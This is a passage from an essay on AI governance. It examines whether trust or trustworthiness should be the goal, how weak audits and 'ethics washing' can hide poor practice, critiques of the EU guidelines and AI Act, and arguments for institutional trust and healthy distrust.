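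A better reply, which Ryan accepts, is that people can trust the organisations behind the machine. In his example, eBay's customers rely on its website but trust the company to deal with fraud. Most proposals for an ecosystem of trust concern whether a developer deserves trust, so the objection largely doesn't apply to them. It still applies to the guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, because they use the word "trustworthy" for the technology as well as for the people who build and use it. Responding to a draft of the guidelines in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, Loi asked which of the two the group meant.

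The objection still matters in practice because loose wording can hide who is responsible. A hospital that says its AI "let patients down" draws attention away from the manager who bought the system without testing it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the related point that every interaction between a person and a machine also involves the humans who developed the machine.

Potter's example of the employer raises a harder problem for attempts to create trust through audits and fines. A developer that behaves well only because it fears them is like that employer, and on Ryan's view the public could rely on it but not trust it. Reliance may be enough while the checks work, but it gives people little reason to be confident about anything the auditors cannot see.

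### Trustworthiness as the target

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that nobody should try to increase trust for its own sake. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she writes that people should place trust "with good judgement". She applies this to audits in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, where she considers them worthwhile only if they show who is trustworthy and who is not.

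O'Neill starts from the fact that trust benefits the person who gives it only when it is well placed, while misplaced trust benefits swindlers. A company can win trust without deserving it, and advertising may cost less than better conduct. A government that sets out to raise trust may therefore reward persuasion. People also cannot learn whom to trust by looking at whom others trust, and O'Neill mocks advertisements that claim 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

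This is a fair criticism of policies that treat trust as a way to increase the use of AI, as the Commission's white paper partly did. But trustworthiness alone is not a sufficient goal either. A developer whose care nobody can recognise bears the cost of that care without winning extra customers. People also suffer when they distrust something safe. O'Neill's example is parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their own and other children to measles.

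O'Neill accepts both points. She wants accountability systems to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give non-experts evidence they can use, which amounts to making warranted trust the goal.

She also thinks that research on whether accountability changes conduct would be more useful than surveys of trust, but far more difficult, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they do. In the Gujarat experiment, which was research of this kind, engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Nobody has done anything comparable for audits of AI developers.

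### Does checking replace trust or wear it away?

Someone who could verify everything would not need to trust. In *Posts in 2018*, Bryson similarly summarises her work with Paul Rauwolf as finding that the more people know, the less they need to trust. If so, "ecosystem of trust" is a strange name for an ecosystem built on verification, which seems meant to make trust unnecessary.

O'Neill replies that verification never removes the need for trust. Auditors check accounts and police officers investigate crimes, but someone can always ask whether the auditors and the police are trustworthy. She thinks the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that at some point people just have to trust.

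An audit moves trust from the developer to the auditor, but a good one also reduces how much people have to take on trust. Suppose developers make 100 safety claims, of which 20 are false. An auditor who confirms the true claims and rejects 15 of the false ones leaves 85 accepted claims, about 6% of them false. If a second auditor, using different methods, rejects three of the remaining five false claims, the share falls to about 2%. People still depend on the auditors but are much less likely to be misled. They can also ask what each auditor took for granted, which the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show.

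Checking may even damage the work it is supposed to improve. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described an "audit explosion" in Britain, as methods from finance spread to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations reshaped themselves to be easy to audit.

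O'Neill gives examples of the harm. Schools had a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers, even if its syllabus was worse. Hospitals could shorten waiting lists by favouring quick procedures over urgent ones. Police spent so long on the paperwork for each prosecution that they prepared fewer cases. She says most people doing such work knew the targets were poor substitutes for the real purpose of their work, but had to meet them anyway.

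O'Neill also observes that reported trust in British institutions fell during the same years in which accountability increased. This is weak evidence that accountability destroyed trust, since many other things changed over that period. O'Neill doubts that the polls measured trust at all, because people who told pollsters they distrusted doctors and the police still wanted operations and still called the police when in trouble. She uses the polls mainly to show that accountability had failed by its supporters' own standard, since they had promised it would restore trust.

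The risk of distorted work is more convincing, and it applies to AI. A developer judged on one safety test could train its models to pass that test or choose an easier one. Its best safety researchers could spend their time writing documents for auditors instead of looking for dangers. A 300-page safety report could be as useless to the public as the medical consent forms O'Neill describes, which are so complicated that patients sign without understanding them. Those forms protect the hospital from lawsuits but give patients no reason to trust it.

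O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves and would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge them. This favours long audits by experts who can follow up what they find over scoring developers on a fixed list of numbers. It does not solve the problem of informing the public, because an expert's careful judgement can be as hard to follow as a consent form.

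### Whose interests the language serves

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, attacked them as soon as they appeared. According to extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

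His political argument does not depend on that definition. He argued that companies and governments wanted large investments in AI to succeed, which required customers who felt safe using it, and that a story about trustworthy AI would help to create those customers. Metzinger concluded that the ethics debate was decoration for an investment strategy. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he also accused companies of prolonging ethical debates to delay laws, a practice he called ethics washing. He had wanted the guidelines to name uses of AI that Europe would never allow, but the final text contained no such red lines and mentioned long-term risks only in a footnote.

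A later review of AI guidelines by IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, supports part of his complaint. It found that most guidelines described trust as a precondition for something else, such as gaining the benefits of AI. They also mixed up trust in people, institutions and technology.

But a rule can protect people even if the people who wrote it hoped to sell them something. Food safety laws protect diners and also help restaurants. Metzinger said that the guidelines, despite their faults, were the best in the world on the subject. He thought that only the next European Commission could realistically set red lines, and in 2021 it did propose banning some uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. The ethics debate did not prevent a law, but the EU later decided to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which gives critics new grounds for suspicion.

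In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, an article on the Commission's 2020 white paper, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh were still disappointed. They saw some good ideas in the proposals but asked whether the group's ethicists had served as a fig leaf.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) criticizes the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act for treating "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". The proposal banned uses with unacceptable risks, but allowed providers to sell a high-risk system if the risks that remained after its safety measures were acceptable.

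Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on values. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags 2,000 of its 100,000 honest claimants as possible fraudsters. The vendor may consider this acceptable, but a claimant who cannot pay the rent during an investigation may not. Under the proposal, developers would make most of these judgements, and the people a system assesses would have no defined role. Laux and colleagues add that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through repeated checks and honest communication, so nobody can settle the matter before a product goes on sale.

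Laux and colleagues also identify a circular problem. Research suggests that people accept the risks of a technology more readily when they trust its regulators. If so, the AI Act can create trust in AI only if people already trust the authorities behind the Act. An easier way to raise trust is to tell people that a human is involved in each decision. The researchers warn that this may work even when the human has almost no influence on the outcome, as when a company employs someone to approve every recommendation the software makes.

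*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* defends the Act. Nobody can investigate every product personally, so people need shortcuts. The Act sets a provider's obligations by category of risk, and the CE mark indicates to buyers that a high-risk system conforms to the rules. On this reading, a buyer relies both on the machine and on the human officials who supervise the process behind the mark. The final Act also gave people a right to complain and, for certain decisions, to receive an explanation.

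This defence works only as well as the supervision, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the CE mark will be based on the provider's own assessment. "Compliant" would describe these products more accurately than "trustworthy", and would not encourage people to be less careful.

### How weak audits protect bad practice

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to look trustworthy without being so. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu argue that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it may excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. A company with something to hide has good reason to buy a poor audit, because regulators and customers may stop asking questions once they see that an audit took place.

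Goodman and Tréhu's clearest example is an assessment of Google's privacy practices. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that success in these assessments had little to do with good privacy practices. The Google assessment suggested that the company had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. One reason is that the assessors compared a company's conduct with its own goals instead of an outside standard. Audits that check whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework have the same weakness.

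A critical audit can also change little. Facebook, now called Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' harsh 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations but not all of them, and nobody could compel it to adopt the rest. The audit also covered only the United States, while campaigners were criticising the company's conduct in other countries.

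The auditors were independent enough to embarrass Facebook, their client, and the company hired a senior official for civil rights. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, later wrote that it had produced important results, though the company's next crisis overshadowed them. The case shows that publishing criticism may not be enough when the company alone decides what to do about it.

Defenders of audits can reply that bad audits are a reason to have better ones. Goodman and Tréhu agree, and want every audit to make clear who carried it out, what it covered, why it took place, and how the auditors reached their conclusions. They also want common standards so that people can compare audits.

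This demand conflicts with O'Neill's warning about standardised measures. A company can choose a test it will pass if there are no common standards, but if the standards are very detailed, it can optimise for the test and neglect everything else. New York City's law on hiring software has some of both problems, since it prescribes how to calculate bias but sets no limit on it. A reasonable compromise is to standardise the conditions of an audit, including the auditor's qualifications, access and duty to publish, while leaving experts free to decide what to investigate. A company would then find it harder to buy an easy audit and could not know exactly which tests it would face.

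Audit-washing will remain a danger under any such rules, because most people will see only that a company has passed an audit. Unless they can find answers to Goodman and Tréhu's four questions, they should give the company no credit for the audit.

### Motives and power

The mechanisms Avin and colleagues proposed mostly don't address motives. But auditors see only part of what a developer does, and its motives influence the rest. Potter's employer might behave very differently if he thought no court would ever hear about it.

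A company's conduct provides some evidence about its motives. A company that reports a failure nobody else would have discovered gives people reason to think it values honesty. Avin and colleagues mention other signs, such as a healthy workplace and clear rules against punishing whistleblowers. But this evidence comes mostly from ordinary situations, so it may be a poor guide to what a company would do if it were about to build something far more powerful than its rivals had.

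Even perfect knowledge of a developer's motives would not show whether it should build a particular system. An audit may not show this either, because it compares the system with a standard. If a government uses facial recognition to identify people at peaceful protests, auditors might find that the software is accurate, secure and equally reliable for every ethnic group, but that accuracy makes matters worse for the protesters. Metzinger made the same point when he warned that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy government or company behave unethically more effectively.

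The best reply is that other institutions can make these decisions. Parliaments can ban a use of AI, courts can strike down a programme, and citizens' panels can say what they would accept. Audits can help them by showing what a system really does. This reply rebuts the charge that audits are useless, but anyone who makes it concedes that a society could have excellent auditors and still give the public no say over AI. A system can meet an auditor's standard without anyone having asked the people it affects whether they wanted it.

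*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that treating trust as compliance favours institutions and developers over users and communities. It also argues that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy, because trust is a moral relationship that people form, maintain or withdraw through experience.

The paper is right that the people affected by a system rarely write the standards for it. But good relationships with those people cannot replace technical checks. A developer could consult a community for years, earn its trust and still store its members' medical records insecurely. The community probably would not discover this by itself.

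### Trust through authority, or healthy distrust?

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) defend public trust as a goal but reject the usual account of how it arises. On that account, a person judges whether an AI system is able, well-meaning and honest, decides whether to accept the risk, and then uses the system or refuses it. Knowles and Richards argue that this fails at every step for ordinary people, who cannot assess the systems, often do not know when they are dealing with one, and rarely have a choice. Most people are subject to AI more than they are users of it, like a child who crosses the road in front of a driverless car without having agreed to any terms of use.

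For this reason, Knowles and Richards think that the public can trust only "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the whole system of rules and enforcement around AI. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to describe what such an institution needs:

- **Recognisable signs.** A white coat in a hospital tells patients that they are dealing with a doctor. AI needs signs that carry an equally settled meaning.
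- **Norms that people can see at work.** If nobody is punished for breaking the rules, the rules lose their authority.
- **Power with limits.** Regulators must be able to act against companies, and other bodies must be able to restrain the regulators.

In their view, the public needs to know that skilled auditors have examined AI systems and that someone has the authority to enforce the auditors' decisions. Auditors would get the facts from companies' own records. Published decisions about particular systems would work like case law, so auditors could judge similar systems consistently. Regulators would build trust by announcing when they had found and stopped a harmful system. Companies that hide bad systems or issue their own certificates would reduce trust.

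Knowles and Richards think that explaining to the public how an AI system works may reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the system themselves. They want people to be able to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI without any technical knowledge. They consider public distrust reasonable until regulation makes that possible.

Their account answers several of the other objections. An institution made up of people can betray the public, so trusting it is not a category mistake. They also reject the idea that trust matters mainly because it leads people to adopt AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, credits them with treating trust as a political relationship between institutions and the public.

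The account's weakness is that an institution can look effective without being so. A regulator could announce three bans a year and inspect almost nothing else. People who saw only the announcements would keep trusting it even if its inspections got worse, so their trust would not be warranted under Jacovi and colleagues' test. An unconcerned public would be especially slow to notice the decline. O'Neill's demand for evidence that non-experts can assess is a better safeguard, though it requires more of people.

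Other researchers argue that some distrust is worth keeping. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) holds that good design should not persuade people to trust a system if they have reason to believe it is being used against their interests. A welfare claimant may accept that fraud-detection software works well and still distrust the agency that uses it. Laux and colleagues note that people from groups that have faced discrimination may reasonably doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else.

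Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, suggest that distrust is more than a low level of trust. Someone may trust a chatbot to write fluent sentences but distrust the facts in them, since chatbots tend to make things up. A survey that placed this person halfway along a single scale would miss both attitudes. Peters and Visser argue that researchers should measure trust and distrust separately, because the aim is for people to use a helpful system while staying alert to its errors.

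Distrust can be misplaced just as trust can, as it was among the parents who refused the measles vaccine, so it needs a similar test. The welfare claimant's distrust is healthy if it would ease after an independent auditor examined the agency's records and found no unfair treatment. If no finding could reduce it, it is only a fixed attitude.

The two positions can be combined. Most people have no time to investigate AI companies, and Knowles and Richards are right that they should not have to. But somebody has to notice when the authorities are failing, and journalists, trade unions and campaign groups often do so because they distrust official assurances. Knowles and Richards also want lawsuits by members of the public and their advocates to help establish what is acceptable, so the unconcerned public they describe still depends on some people being suspicious enough to sue.
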